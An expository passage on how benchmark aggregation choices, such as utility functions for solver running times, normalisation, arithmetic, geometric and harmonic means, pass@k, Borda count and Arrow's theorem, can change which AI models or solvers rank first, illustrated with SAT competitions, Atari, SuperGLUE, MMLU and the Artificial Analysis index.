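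Graham and colleagues measured what a user loses by optimising the wrong utility. They used running times for 972 randomly chosen settings of minisat on 20,118 instances, and picked the best setting under each of four utilities. Two were the straight line and the exponential. The third, the Pareto utility, stays at 1 up to a certain time and then falls as a power of the running time, which suits someone who knows only the rough size of the limit. The fourth, the log-Laplace utility, is a smoother version that falls from the start. The table shows the utility the user gets as a share of what the best setting for that user would give.

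| User's true utility | Setting chosen by straight line | By exponential | By Pareto | By log-Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.000 | 0.662 | 0.976 | 0.705 |
| Exponential | 0.732 | 1.000 | 0.691 | 0.995 |
| Pareto | 0.998 | 0.835 | 1.000 | 0.856 |
| Log-Laplace | 0.649 | 0.994 | 0.630 | 1.000 |

The straight line and the Pareto utility can replace each other with almost no loss, and so can the exponential and the log-Laplace. A user who chooses by a utility from the other pair loses between 14% and 37%. The loss can therefore be large, but these figures don't establish its usual size, because they come from one solver, one collection of instances and one choice of parameters for each curve.

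The same paper rescored the 2021 SAT Competition's parallel track, for solvers that use many processors at once. Each utility function gave a different top three.

Graham and colleagues (2025) later reanalysed the 42 solvers of the 2023 competition and found more agreement. The winner, SBVA-sbva_cadical, first-order dominates only two rivals, the solvers ranked 8th and 16th (PReLearn-kissat-PReLearn-kissat and PReLearn-kissat-PReLearn-tern-kissat). Neither can beat it on the competition's instances under any score that averages a decreasing function of running time, though purse scoring might still rank one of them higher for solving unusual instances. The winner also beats the 21st-ranked solver under any utility that assigns the same value to all runs below about 10 seconds, because their cumulative curves cross only below that point. Fewer than 10% of all successful runs were that short.

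For the other rivals, the order can depend on the utility. With the limit at 5,000 seconds, the winner stays first whatever the value of c. Switching from PAR-2 to the capped mean moves solvers by 1.3 places on average, and switching to counting solved instances moves them by 0.8. The time limit had more influence here than the penalty factor. Lowering the limit to 1,000 seconds moves solvers by four places on average, and below about 1,000 seconds the fourth-ranked solver, Kissat_MAB_prop-no_sym, comes first.

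Counting solved instances can still give a noticeably different order. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) tests solvers on problems with arithmetic constraints over true-or-false variables. This year it replaced the number of solved instances with PAR-2 as its main score. In its largest optimisation track, Local-PB wins under both rules, but the sixth-placed solver would have come second under the old one, because it solved 354 of the 585 instances, more than any of the solvers in second to fifth place. The organisers ended their presentation of the results by advising against taking the rankings too seriously.

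All of these comparisons rescore solvers whose developers knew the official rule, and developers adapt to the rule they expect. *International Competition on Graph Counting Algorithms 2023* (2023) describes an entrant, Drifters, that spent 100 seconds preparing for each instance. This did little harm to its score in a contest that counted solved instances, but it fell in the ranking when the organisers recalculated the results with PAR-2. The organisers note that its developers would not have used this strategy if PAR-2 had been the official score.

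### When organisers don't know the users' utilities

One objection is that a competition has many users, and its organisers can't know what each of them wants. In 2009 the SAT Competition let the people who had submitted solvers vote on the scoring scheme. The vote settled which rule to use, but submitters have an interest in the result and may want different things from users.

Maximum entropy helps if organisers know a little about users' time limits, but they first have to decide which scale of time is the natural one, because the result depends on it. If they know only that the limit is at most an hour and apply the method to the limit itself, they get the straight line, which gives a one-minute run a score of 0.98. If they apply it to the logarithm of the limit, with a lower bound of a thousandth of a second, all orders of magnitude become equally likely, and a one-minute run scores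 only 0.27. Graham and colleagues used this second curve for their own experiments in 2025 because it distinguishes between solvers at many time scales.

The 2025 paper suggests calculating the results for a family of utilities. For each limit k, it plots every solver's regret, which is how far the solver's mean utility falls short of the best solver's. A user who knows that the limit will be well above 1,000 seconds can choose the 2023 winner, and one who expects less time can choose the fourth-ranked solver. For someone who doesn't know, the fourth-ranked solver is the safer choice, because its regret is never very large, while the winner's can be relatively large when time is short. This approach needs only the running times the competition has already collected. It covers only the utilities that someone chose to plot, though the paper also tries the exponential family, where the same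 two solvers are best over a wide range.

Comparing regrets under different utilities again depends on how the utilities are scaled. Suppose the winner has a regret of 0 with a long limit and 0.05 with a short one, and its rival has 0.03 with the long limit and 0 with the short one. The rival has the smaller maximum regret. Doubling the utility for the long limit leaves every ranking under that limit unchanged but raises the rival's regret there to 0.06, so the winner now has the smaller maximum. Graham and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by giving every user a utility of 1 for an immediate answer and 0 for a failure. This convention is reasonable, but it treats a failure as equally serious for all users, and some may need the answer far more than others.

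An organiser who must name a single winner could average the users' utilities. If half of the users need an answer within 1,000 seconds and the other half within 5,000, the average utility is 1 for runs below 1,000 seconds, 0.5 for runs between 1,000 and 5,000, and 0 after that. This curve satisfies the axioms too, but the 0.5 is right only if an answer is worth the same to both halves.

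## What happens when results on different tests are averaged?

AI benchmarks usually consist of several tests, and leaderboards often rank models by their average score across them. One test may count correct answers and another points in a video game, so anyone who averages them has to decide how many points on one are worth a point on the other. Evaluators often make this decision without noticing, through their choice of units. An organiser who averages the utilities of users with different deadlines has the same problem, because someone must decide whose answer is worth more.

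### A separate scale for each test

Suppose model A scores 60 on one test and 400 on another, and model B scores 50 and 420. Their means are 230 and 235, so B leads. If we divide all scores on the second test by 10, they become 40 and 42. The means are now 50 and 46, so A leads.

A is 10 points ahead on the first test and 20 points behind on the second. If the tests have weights w₁ and w₂, A's lead in the weighted total is 10w₁ − 20w₂, so A comes first when the first test has more than twice the weight of the second. Dividing the second test's scores by 10 has the same effect as dividing its weight by 10.

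Adding a different constant to each test's scores doesn't change how models rank on average. If we add 1,000 points to every model's score on the second test, B is still 20 points ahead on that test, and both totals rise by 1,000. This differs from shifting only some of a lottery's outcomes, because every model has exactly one score on every test.

Real leaderboards are often missing some scores, and adding a constant to every score on one test can then change the ranking. Suppose A scores 60 and 40 on two tests, while B scores 55 on the first and hasn't taken the second. If each model's mean covers only the tests it has taken, B leads with 55 to A's 50. Adding 20 points to every score on the second test raises A's mean to 60 and leaves B's at 55, so A takes the lead.

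If scores can take any value, only two kinds of change preserve how models rank by mean score: adding a constant to each test's scores, which may differ between tests, and multiplying all scores by the same positive number. A model that gains d points on one test and loses d on the other keeps the same mean. To preserve this tie, the transformed gain must equal the transformed loss, whatever the model's starting scores. A gain of d must therefore raise the transformed score by the same amount on both tests and at every point on both scales, so the two transformations are straight lines with the same slope.

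### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that gives a reason to add up weighted scores. He asked how a society should rank policies that affect several people. He assumed that each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that society's preferences satisfy them too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant. The weights are positive if society also prefers any lottery that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

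To apply this to a benchmark, we can imagine one user for each test, who cares only about the model's performance on that test. The evaluator chooses one model for all of them. With two users, for example, model P might give them utilities of 1 and 0, model Q 0 and 1, and model R 0.5 each. Choosing between P and Q by a coin flip gives each user an expected utility of 0.5, the same as R. Both users are therefore indifferent between R and the coin flip, so the evaluator must be too, and R's overall value must be halfway between the values of P and Q. Repeating this argument with other models and probabilities rules out everything except a weighted sum of the users' utilities plus a constant. Taking the minimum fails, for example, because it gives R a value of 0.5 and both P and Q a value of 0.

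Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights. Each user's preferences determine their utility only up to shifts and positive rescaling. If we multiply the second user's utilities by 10 and divide their weight by 10, the ranking stays the same, so "equal weights" has no meaning until we choose units that make the two users' utilities comparable. Harsanyi's assumptions also cover only cases in which the users don't disagree, so they can't determine how large a gain for one user makes up for a loss to another.

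The assumption about indifference is open to dispute. A single user who needs a model to be both accurate and polite may have no use for P or Q, and may therefore prefer R to the coin flip. That user has a reason to choose a rule that penalises uneven scores.

Leaving a test out of a benchmark gives it a weight of zero. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 55 models on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks, by averaging their scores over each of the 70 possible choices of four tasks. Six models came first at least once, and there were almost 60 different top threes.

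An evaluator who can't justify exact weights can still report how much the result depends on them. If model A scores 60 and 40 on two tests and model B scores 50 and 55, A has the higher weighted average only if the first test gets more than 60% of the total weight. A model that scores higher than another on every test has the higher average under any positive weights.

### Random players and human players

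Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, have long tested their programs on Atari video games. Scores in different games aren't comparable, so they usually report a human-normalised score:

normalised score = (program's score − random player's score) / (human's score − random player's score)

A random player therefore gets 0 and the human gets 1. If we average over games, subtracting the random player's score doesn't change any choices, but the division sets each game's weight. The table shows the reference scores for four games, as given in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026). The last column is the number of game points that raises the normalised score by 1.

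| Game | Random player | Human | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 12.0 |
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 28.8 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 35.3 |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 69,546.4 |

One point in Pong counts as much as about 1,970 points in Private Eye. Averaging scores from different games requires some conversion, but this one depends on how good the human testers were at each game. The best possible result in Pong is 21 points, a normalised score of 1.18. In Boxing it is 100 points, a normalised score of 8.3, so perfect play adds about seven times as much to the total in Boxing as in Pong.

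Researchers also choose which humans set the reference score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes naive from expert players, and uses reference scores from professional game testers. *GDI* (2021) objects that the usual human baseline is far below the best human players, and discusses human world records as an alternative. If the records, measured from the random player's score, were the same multiple of the old baseline in every game, switching to them would divide every normalised score by that multiple and leave the ranking unchanged. If the multiple differs between games, the switch changes the games' relative weights in the average.

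Games in which programs can far outscore the human dominate the plain mean. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) names Breakout, Boxing and Krull as games that would inflate the mean on a benchmark of 26 Atari games. Many researchers used the median instead, but Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, point out that a program could score zero on almost half the games without changing its median. They also trained five algorithms 100 times each on the 26 games and found that comparing medians reliably took roughly 50 to 100 runs per algorithm, while most papers used three to five.

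Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the normalised scores from all games and runs, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. It varies less from one set of runs to another than the median does. It can also give a different order from the mean, as results on 56 games in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) show:

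| Algorithm | Mean | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA-Macro | 18.01 | 2.69 |
| IMPALA | 16.55 | 3.17 |
| DQN | 9.49 | 1.89 |
| PPO | 4.47 | 1.90 |

IMPALA-Macro scores higher than IMPALA on the mean but lower on the interquartile mean. DQN's mean is twice PPO's, but their interquartile means are almost equal.

Shifting each game's scores by a different amount can change the ranking under the interquartile mean or the median, because both compare scores from different games to decide which ones to discard. Suppose one program scores 0, 4, 4 and 4 in four games, and another scores 0, 1, 5 and 9. Without their lowest and highest scores, their means are 4 and 3. If we add 10 to both programs' scores in the first game, different games are discarded, and the means become 4 and 7. The random player's score, which made no difference to the ranking under a plain mean, can therefore change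 which program wins.

### How a third model can decide the winner

Evaluators without a human baseline often use the models themselves as reference points. In min-max scaling, the worst model on each test gets 0, the best gets 1, and the others fall in between in proportion to their scores. Each test's weight in the average then depends on the gap between its best and worst scores, so adding or removing a model can change how the others rank.

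Model A scores 60 on the first test and 40 on the second, while model B scores 50 and 55. The table shows their scores after min-max scaling, first on their own and then with either of two versions of a third model, C.

| Models compared | A | B | Mean of A | Mean of B | First test's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 60% |
| With C at (55, 0) | 1, 0.73 | 0, 1 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 85% |
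| With C at (0, 50) | 1, 0 | 0.83, 1 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 20% |

C comes last in both cases, but its scores determine whether A or B comes first. Its zero on one test widens the range of scores, which shrinks the rescaled gap between A and B on that test. A company that wanted its model to win could enter a second, deliberately weak model. Fixing the two reference values in advance prevents this.

Another common method is to convert scores to z-scores, by subtracting the average score of all models on a test and dividing by the standard deviation. A model's z-score therefore depends on the other models too. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024) note this drawback in *How Aligned Are Different Alignment Metrics?*, a study of Brain-Score, which is a benchmark that measures how closely image-recognition models resemble human and monkey vision. Brain-Score takes the plain mean of a neural score, which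 compares models with brain recordings, and a behavioural score, which compares their judgements with human judgements.

The behavioural score influences the overall score more than the neural score does, even though the two have equal weights, because behavioural scores are higher and vary more. Ahlert and colleagues found that the behavioural score alone explained 95.25% of the variance in the overall score, and the neural score alone 33.33%. (The percentages can add up to more than 100 because the two scores are correlated.) The two best models overall ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural score.

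Whether this is a fault depends on what the points mean. If all models are almost equally good at a task, that task shouldn't have much influence on the choice between them. But if one test's scores vary less only because of how its designers defined them, there is no particular reason to consider equal weights on the raw scores fair.

### Ratios and the geometric mean

Computer engineers argued about averages long before AI researchers did, because they compared computers by their running times on a set of programs. Suppose computer X takes 1 second on one program and 1,000 seconds on another, while computer Y takes 10 and 100 seconds. To put the programs on the same scale, engineers can divide each time by a reference computer's time on the same program. If X is the reference, Y's ratios are 10 and 0.1, which average 5.05. If Y is the reference, X's ratios are 0.1 and 10, which also average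 5.05. Whichever computer is not the reference therefore appears about five times slower.

| Summary | X | Y | Better computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time relative to X | 1 | 5.05 | X |
| Mean time relative to Y | 5.05 | 1 | Y |
| Geometric mean of times | 31.6 | 31.6 | Tie |
| Total time in seconds | 1,001 | 110 | Y |
| Arithmetic mean of rates | 0.50 | 0.055 | X |
| Harmonic mean of rates | 0.002 | 0.018 | Y |

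Philip Fleming and John Wallace argued in 1986 that people should summarise such ratios with the geometric mean, the n-th root of the product of n numbers. Dividing one program's times by a constant divides every computer's geometric mean by the same factor, so the choice of reference can't change the ranking. The geometric mean also ranks computers in the same order as the average logarithm of their times. Dividing each program's times by its own constant subtracts the same amount from every computer's average logarithm, which leaves that order unchanged.

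The geometric mean is the only mean that treats the programs alike and for which the average of ratios always equals the ratio of the averages. To see why, let M(x, y) be any mean of two times with these properties. Because it preserves ratios, it also preserves products, so M(x, y) × M(y, x) = M(xy, xy). The right-hand side is xy, since the average of two equal numbers is that number. The left-hand side is M(x, y)², since the order of the programs doesn't matter. Therefore M(x, y) = √(xy).

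James Smith objected in 1988 that a single number for a computer's performance should reflect how long it takes to do its work. X and Y have the same geometric mean, but someone who runs each program once waits nine times longer with X. For speeds rather than times, Smith recommended the harmonic mean, which is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The last two rows of the table use each computer's speed in runs per second. The arithmetic mean favours X because of its high speed on the short program, while the harmonic mean ranks the computers in the same order as total time does.

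Smith's argument is stronger when the evaluator knows what the computer will be used for. Total time ranks the computers correctly if the user runs both programs equally often. If the user runs the short program n times for each run of the long one, X takes n + 1,000 seconds and Y takes 10n + 100, so X is better when n is above 100. The geometric mean needs no reference computer, but using it is also a judgement about what matters, because halving the time on a one-second program makes up for doubling it on a 1,000-second program. That may be reasonable for a benchmark whose programs represent many unknown tasks of different sizes.

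*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) cites Fleming and Wallace for its use of the geometric mean. The benchmark has 100 forecasting tasks, and divides each model's error on a task by the error of a simple baseline that repeats the values from the previous season. Half the baseline's error on one task and twice its error on another then cancel out. The benchmark raises ratios below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowers those above 100 to 100, and Shchur and colleagues note that the choice of baseline can't change the ranking as long as all ratios stay within these limits. However, the choice can also matter when a model crashes on a task, because the model is then given the baseline's error, so a better baseline would mean a smaller penalty for crashing.

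When scores have no natural zero, the choice of zero can change which model has the higher geometric mean, but not which has the higher arithmetic mean. Suppose two models take two multiple-choice tests with four possible answers per question. The first gets 30% and 90% right, and the second gets 50% on both. Their geometric means are 52 and 50, so the first model leads. Random guessing would get 25% on average, so an evaluator might subtract 25 points from every score. That leaves the first model with 5 and 65 and the second with 25 and 25. Their geometric means are now 18 and 25, so the second model leads. With arithmetic means, the first model leads by 10 points both before and after the subtraction.

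Measuring errors instead of successes can also reverse the models' ranking. If one model gets 99% and 50% right on two tests and another gets 90% and 56%, the geometric means of their accuracies are 70.4% and 71.0%, so the second model ranks slightly higher. But the geometric means of their error rates are 7.1% and 21.0%, which puts the first model well ahead.

A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so a model with scores of 0 and 100 ties with one that scores 0 and 1. Evaluators sometimes add a small constant to every score to avoid this, but the size of the constant can then affect the ranking. Negative scores are a bigger problem. Rascoussier, Billot and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Solver Evaluation with a Normalized Signed Primal Integral*, score programs that plan delivery routes against the best known route for each problem. A program that finds a better route early enough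 gets a negative score, and they note that this rules out an ordinary geometric mean.

### Several attempts at each question

A similar choice arises within a single test when a model can try each question more than once. In pass@k, a question counts as solved if at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each sampled answer to a question has success probability p, the model solves the question with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, as in best-of-n selection. The model's score is the average of these probabilities over all questions.

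Suppose one model solves each of two questions with probability 0.45, while another always solves the first and never the second. With one attempt per question, their average scores are 0.45 and 0.50. With two attempts, the first model's chance of solving each question at least once is 1 − 0.55² ≈ 0.70, which is also its average. The second model's average is still 0.50, so the first model now leads.

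Pass@k never reverses the order of two models on a single question, because 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ rises with p, the chance that one attempt succeeds. It can reverse the order of their averages across questions because the formula is curved. With two attempts, raising p from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.17 to the score, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.03. Pass@k thus gives more weight to improvements on hard questions, and researchers can use the same effect to change how much each prompt counts in training.

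A user who needs the model to succeed every time has the opposite preference. The chance that all k attempts are correct, often written pass^k, is pᵏ. With two attempts, the first model scores 0.45² ≈ 0.20 and the second scores 0.50. Pass@k suits someone who can easily recognise a correct answer, for example by running tests on a program, while pass^k is for someone who can't check the answers.

Evaluators have to estimate these chances from a limited number of samples. If c of n sampled answers to a question are correct, it is better to calculate the share of all possible groups of k samples that contain at least one correct answer than to insert c/n for p. Inserting c/n gives too low a result on average when k is above 1. For example, if one of five answers is correct, four of the ten possible pairs contain it, so the estimate for k = 2 is 0.40. Inserting p = 0.2 into the formula gives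 0.36.

### How much do real rankings change?

In some benchmarks, the kind of mean hardly affects the ranking. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 26 language models handle long inputs. It combined each model's three category scores with the harmonic mean, which penalises weak categories. A model with scores of 90, 90 and 30 gets 54, while its arithmetic mean is 70. The arithmetic and geometric means gave almost the same ranking as the harmonic mean, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995, and no model moved by more than three places. Even taking the lowest of the three scores gave a correlation of 0.945 for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens (pieces of words), and 0.988 for inputs of up to a million.

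This test covers only the last step of the calculation, because Huang and colleagues didn't change the category scores, which are mostly arithmetic means. The ranking depended more on what they measured than on how they combined the scores. When they extended the longest input from 128,000 tokens to a million, 20 of the 26 models changed rank, and GPT-5.2 fell from fourth to eighth.

In Brain-Score, the method of combining scores matters much more. When Ahlert and colleagues converted the metrics to z-scores before averaging, the new ranking correlated at 0.92 with the original. When they instead averaged each model's rank on every metric, the correlation was only 0.47. A correlation that low leaves a lot of room for models to change places, which makes it hard to accept their description of the differences as arguably not dramatic.

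The benchmarks probably differ in this way because models that do well on one part of ATLAS tend to do well on the others. The average rank correlation between seven of its eight abilities was 0.64 for the shorter inputs. Among 80 models scored on all 69 vision metrics that Ahlert and colleagues considered, the average correlation between metrics was only 0.198. When tests rank models similarly, any reasonable weights will give a similar overall order, but otherwise the order depends on the weights.

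Shavrina and Malykh (2021), in *How not to Lie with a Benchmark*, report larger effects from changing the type of mean. They recalculated four language model leaderboards with geometric and harmonic means. The human baseline rose from 16th place to first on GLUE and from third to first on SuperGLUE. The order of the systems on the other two, XTREME and XGLUE, didn't change. They conclude that people were still ahead of the models on GLUE and SuperGLUE.

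The SuperGLUE result doesn't support their case for the geometric mean, because they changed the set of tasks as well. Their arithmetic means cover eight tasks, and their geometric means cover ten. The two extra tasks are diagnostic tests on which people did much better than DeBERTa, the leading model. Recalculating both means on the same tasks from the scores in their paper gives the following results:

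| Tasks and mean | Human | DeBERTa | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight tasks, arithmetic | 89.8 | 90.3 | DeBERTa |
| Eight tasks, geometric | 89.1 | 89.9 | DeBERTa |
| Ten tasks, arithmetic | 89.4 | 88.3 | Human |
| Ten tasks, geometric | 88.7 | 87.6 | Human |

The leader changed because of the two added tasks, not the different mean. The GLUE result may have the same problem. DeBERTa's geometric mean on GLUE is 4.5 points below its arithmetic mean, a much larger gap than the task scores in the paper would produce.

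Changing the reference values may also have little effect in practice. Rascoussier and colleagues rescored 8,800 runs of route-planning programs after updating the best known result for 54 of 212 problems. The scores changed, but the ranking of the programs stayed the same in every group of problems. A scoring rule that treats every route more than 10% above the best known cost as missing had slightly more effect. It reversed one of 60 comparisons between programs and greatly reduced the measured gap between the weakest program and the next weakest.

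### A current composite index

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used ranking of language models, is a weighted arithmetic mean. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 combines nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Within coding, FrontierCode 2.0 has 15% of the index's total weight and Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 10%, so a gain of two points on FrontierCode offsets a loss of three on Terminal-Bench.

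In Raschka's (2026) example of how the categories combine, Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 in the general category. The arithmetic mean is 26.05, close to the official total of 26.0. The geometric mean of the four scores would be 23.7, because the low science score reduces it more.

A strong result in one category can thus offset a weak one in another, but some of the evaluations are stricter about individual tasks. In AutomationBench-AA, where models carry out office tasks in simulated business software, a model gets no credit for a task if it breaks any of the task's safeguards, however many objectives it completes.

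One evaluation, AA-Briefcase, produces a rating based mainly on head-to-head comparisons of the models' work, so it has no natural range from 0 to 100. Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The subtraction doesn't affect the ranking unless a rating reaches one of the limits, but the division determines how much each rating point counts in the index. AA-Briefcase and FrontierCode each have a weight of 15%, so an increase of 100 rating points on AA-Briefcase counts as much as five percentage points on FrontierCode. If Artificial Analysis divided by 1,000 instead, the same increase would count as much as ten percentage points, although the official weight of AA-Briefcase would still be 15%.

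Because these limits are fixed, adding a weak model can't change the scale, whereas it can with min-max scaling. Artificial Analysis also freezes each model's rating when it adds the model to the index, so later comparisons don't change the model's total. The disadvantage is that models added months apart are rated on different sets of comparisons.

The weights change from one version to the next. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis still weighted agent tasks and general ability at 30% each, and coding and scientific reasoning at 20% each. Claude Fable 5.1 then scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on AA-Briefcase and on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, while Astra scored higher on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA. SciCode isn't among the nine evaluations in version 5.0.1, so Claude Fable 5.1's advantage on it no longer counts.

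## Do rankings, win rates and fitted ratings remove the need for a common scale?

Evaluators can avoid choosing units for each test by using only the models' order on it. Dividing one test's scores by 1,000 instead of 2,000 then makes no difference, because the order stays the same. Several election rules use only rankings, and researchers have applied them to benchmarks by treating the tests as voters and the models as candidates.

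### Borda count, mean win rate and pairwise majority

The table shows the scores of four models on three tests.

| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| Second | 80 | 70 | 30 | 20 |
| Third | 40 | 55 | 50 | 45 |

The Borda count gives a model one point for every model it beats on a test, and adds up the points across tests. B gets 2, 2 and 3 points, for a total of 7. A gets 6, C 4 and D 1, so B comes first. The mean win rate is the share of the other models that a model beats, averaged over the tests, which is 78% for B and 67% for A. Without ties, a model's mean win rate is its Borda count divided by a fixed number, so the two rules give the same ranking.

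Under pairwise majority, one model ranks above another if it is ahead on more tests. A is ahead of every other model on two of the three tests, so A ranks first.

An evaluator could square the scores on the first test and take logarithms on the second without changing any of these results. Each test can have its own increasing transformation, as long as the same one is applied to every model. If the evaluator compared mean scores instead, only straight-line changes with the same slope on every test would be guaranteed to preserve the comparison.

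### Rescaling and real leaderboards

*What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) compares the mean with the Borda count on artificial scores for 20 systems on 20 tasks, where the correct order is known. Multiplying one task's scores by a constant didn't change the Borda ranking. But the ranking by means put more than 90% of pairs in the wrong order when the constant was 2 in one setting, and when it was 7 in another where the systems differed more clearly.

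A random order would get only about half of the pairs wrong, so they had probably reversed the systems' order on the rescaled task, as they did in a related experiment. As the factor grows, the ranking by means approaches the ranking on the rescaled task. That ranking may be a good one, so their conclusion that a large enough factor always produces an arbitrarily large error in the mean is too strong.

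In the related experiment, reversing two, three or five of the 20 tasks, depending on the setting, was enough to push the mean's error above 75%. A method that ranked systems within each task and then combined the rankings withstood up to about ten reversals. The design somewhat favours ranks, because neighbouring systems were one point apart on the reversed tasks and at most one point apart on the others.

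On real leaderboards, the two rules agreed much more. Colombo and colleagues recalculated three rankings of language systems, and the Borda count and the mean gave the same winner on all three. The rank correlations were 0.92 on GLUE (105 systems), 0.91 on SuperGLUE (24) and 0.82 on XTREME (15). On XTREME, the system with the third-highest mean came sixth by Borda count. The Borda rankings also changed less than the mean rankings when the researchers dropped some of the tasks.

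Using only ranks still leaves a choice of how to combine them. One method ranks the systems on every text and adds up all the ranks at once. Another combines the ranks separately for each metric first, then combines the results. On nine datasets with scores for individual texts, the correlation between the two resulting rankings was never above 0.28 and was sometimes slightly negative. On eight of the nine datasets, these two methods and the plain mean chose three different winners.

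### How the list of rivals sets the spacing

In the table of four models, B has the highest Borda count. If C and D withdraw, A gets 2 points and B gets 1, so A comes first even though neither model's scores have changed. C and D matter because they fall between B and A on the third test, which raises B's lead over A on that test from one point to three. The Borda count replaces the distance between two scores with the number of models in between. As with min-max scaling, B's developer could therefore gain by entering extra models.

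The same thing happens with real models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranks models on each of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, by their average rank on accuracy, running time and length of output. In world history, Claude 3 Opus was third and GPT-3.5 was fifth. Adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15 models already on the list, moved GPT-3.5 up to fourth and Claude 3 Opus down to fifth. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

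Ranks also ignore the size of each lead. A model that scores 0.1 points higher than another on two tests and 70 points lower on a third wins by pairwise majority. Flan-T5 could rank in the middle by win rate despite its many very poor answers for this reason. When two models are almost equal, random variation in their scores can decide which one gets a full win.

The question of how much each test should count also remains under these rules. A win on one test makes up for a loss to the same rival on another, whatever the tests measure, and splitting a test into two similar ones doubles its influence.

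### Majority cycles

Pairwise majority doesn't depend on which other models are on the list, because the comparison of two models uses only their own results. But it may not produce a ranking at all. Gordienko and colleagues give an example from the formal logic exam in MMLU, where less time and shorter output are better:

| Place | Accuracy | Running time | Length of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (1.00) |
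| Second | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (1.17) |
| Third | GPT-3.5 (0.40) | GPT-4 (0.49) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Each model loses to another by two measures to one, so no model beats both of the others. The French mathematician Condorcet described such cycles among voters in 1785. Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of three accuracy and efficiency measures and found a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

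### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no other way of combining rankings solves both problems. Applied to a benchmark, his theorem concerns four conditions:

- Coherence: whatever the rankings on the tests, the rule combines them into one overall ranking without cycles.
- Unanimity: if A is above B on every test, A is above B overall.
- Independence of other models: the overall order of A and B depends only on their order on each test.
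- No dictator: there is no single test whose winner in every comparison is also the overall winner, whatever happens on the other tests.

If there are at least three models and two tests, no rule that uses only rankings can meet all four conditions. The Borda count violates independence of other models, and pairwise majority violates coherence.

We can prove a simple case with three tests and a rule that treats all tests alike and all models alike. Independence of other models then means that the order of two models can depend only on how many tests each one wins. If winning two of the three tests puts a model first, the formal logic rankings produce a cycle. If the model with only one win came first instead, the cycle would run in the opposite direction. So a two-to-one result must count as a tie.

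Now suppose the three tests rank the models A, C, B, then A, B, C, and then C, A, B. A is above C on two of the three tests, and C is above B on two of the three. A two-to-one split means a tie, so A ties with C and C ties with B. A coherent overall ranking must then also have A and B tie, but A is above B on every test, so that tie violates unanimity. Arrow's theorem shows that treating tests or models unequally doesn't help, unless one test decides everything.

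Arrow's theorem doesn't cover the mean of raw scores, because the mean uses the sizes of the scores. The mean never produces a cycle, and its order of two models depends only on their own scores. But it needs a common scale, so evaluators who give up that scale also have to give up one of Arrow's conditions.

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) applied Arrow's theorem to benchmarks and tested how stable existing ones are. They measured how much the rankings on a benchmark's tasks disagree (its diversity) and how much irrelevant changes affect its overall ranking (its sensitivity). Social Foundations of Computation's *BenchBench* (2024), the software based on this research, includes irrelevant changes such as adding weak models and changing a metric in ways that shouldn't matter. Zhang and Hardt studied seven benchmarks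 that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings, and found that more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. A benchmark whose tasks all ranked the models the same way would be perfectly stable, but any one of its tasks would give the same ranking.

### When majorities produce a ranking

Arrow's coherence condition covers every possible set of rankings, but real metrics may never produce the troublesome ones. Gordienko and colleagues study three patterns that rule out cycles. (For the first two, the number of metrics must be odd.)

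Rankings are single-peaked if we can place the models along a line so that, on every metric, rank falls as we move away from the best model in either direction. For the exam on human aging, we can use the order GPT-4-1106, GPT-4-0613, GPT-3.5. GPT-4-1106 is the most accurate, GPT-3.5 is the fastest and GPT-4-0613 has the shortest output. GPT-4-0613 never comes last on any metric, which is enough to prevent a cycle among three models, and it beats each of the others on two of the three metrics.

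Rankings are group-separable if we can split every set of models into two parts so that each metric puts one part entirely above the other. This can happen when some models are both less accurate and slower than the rest. The last pattern is near-consensus, where any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

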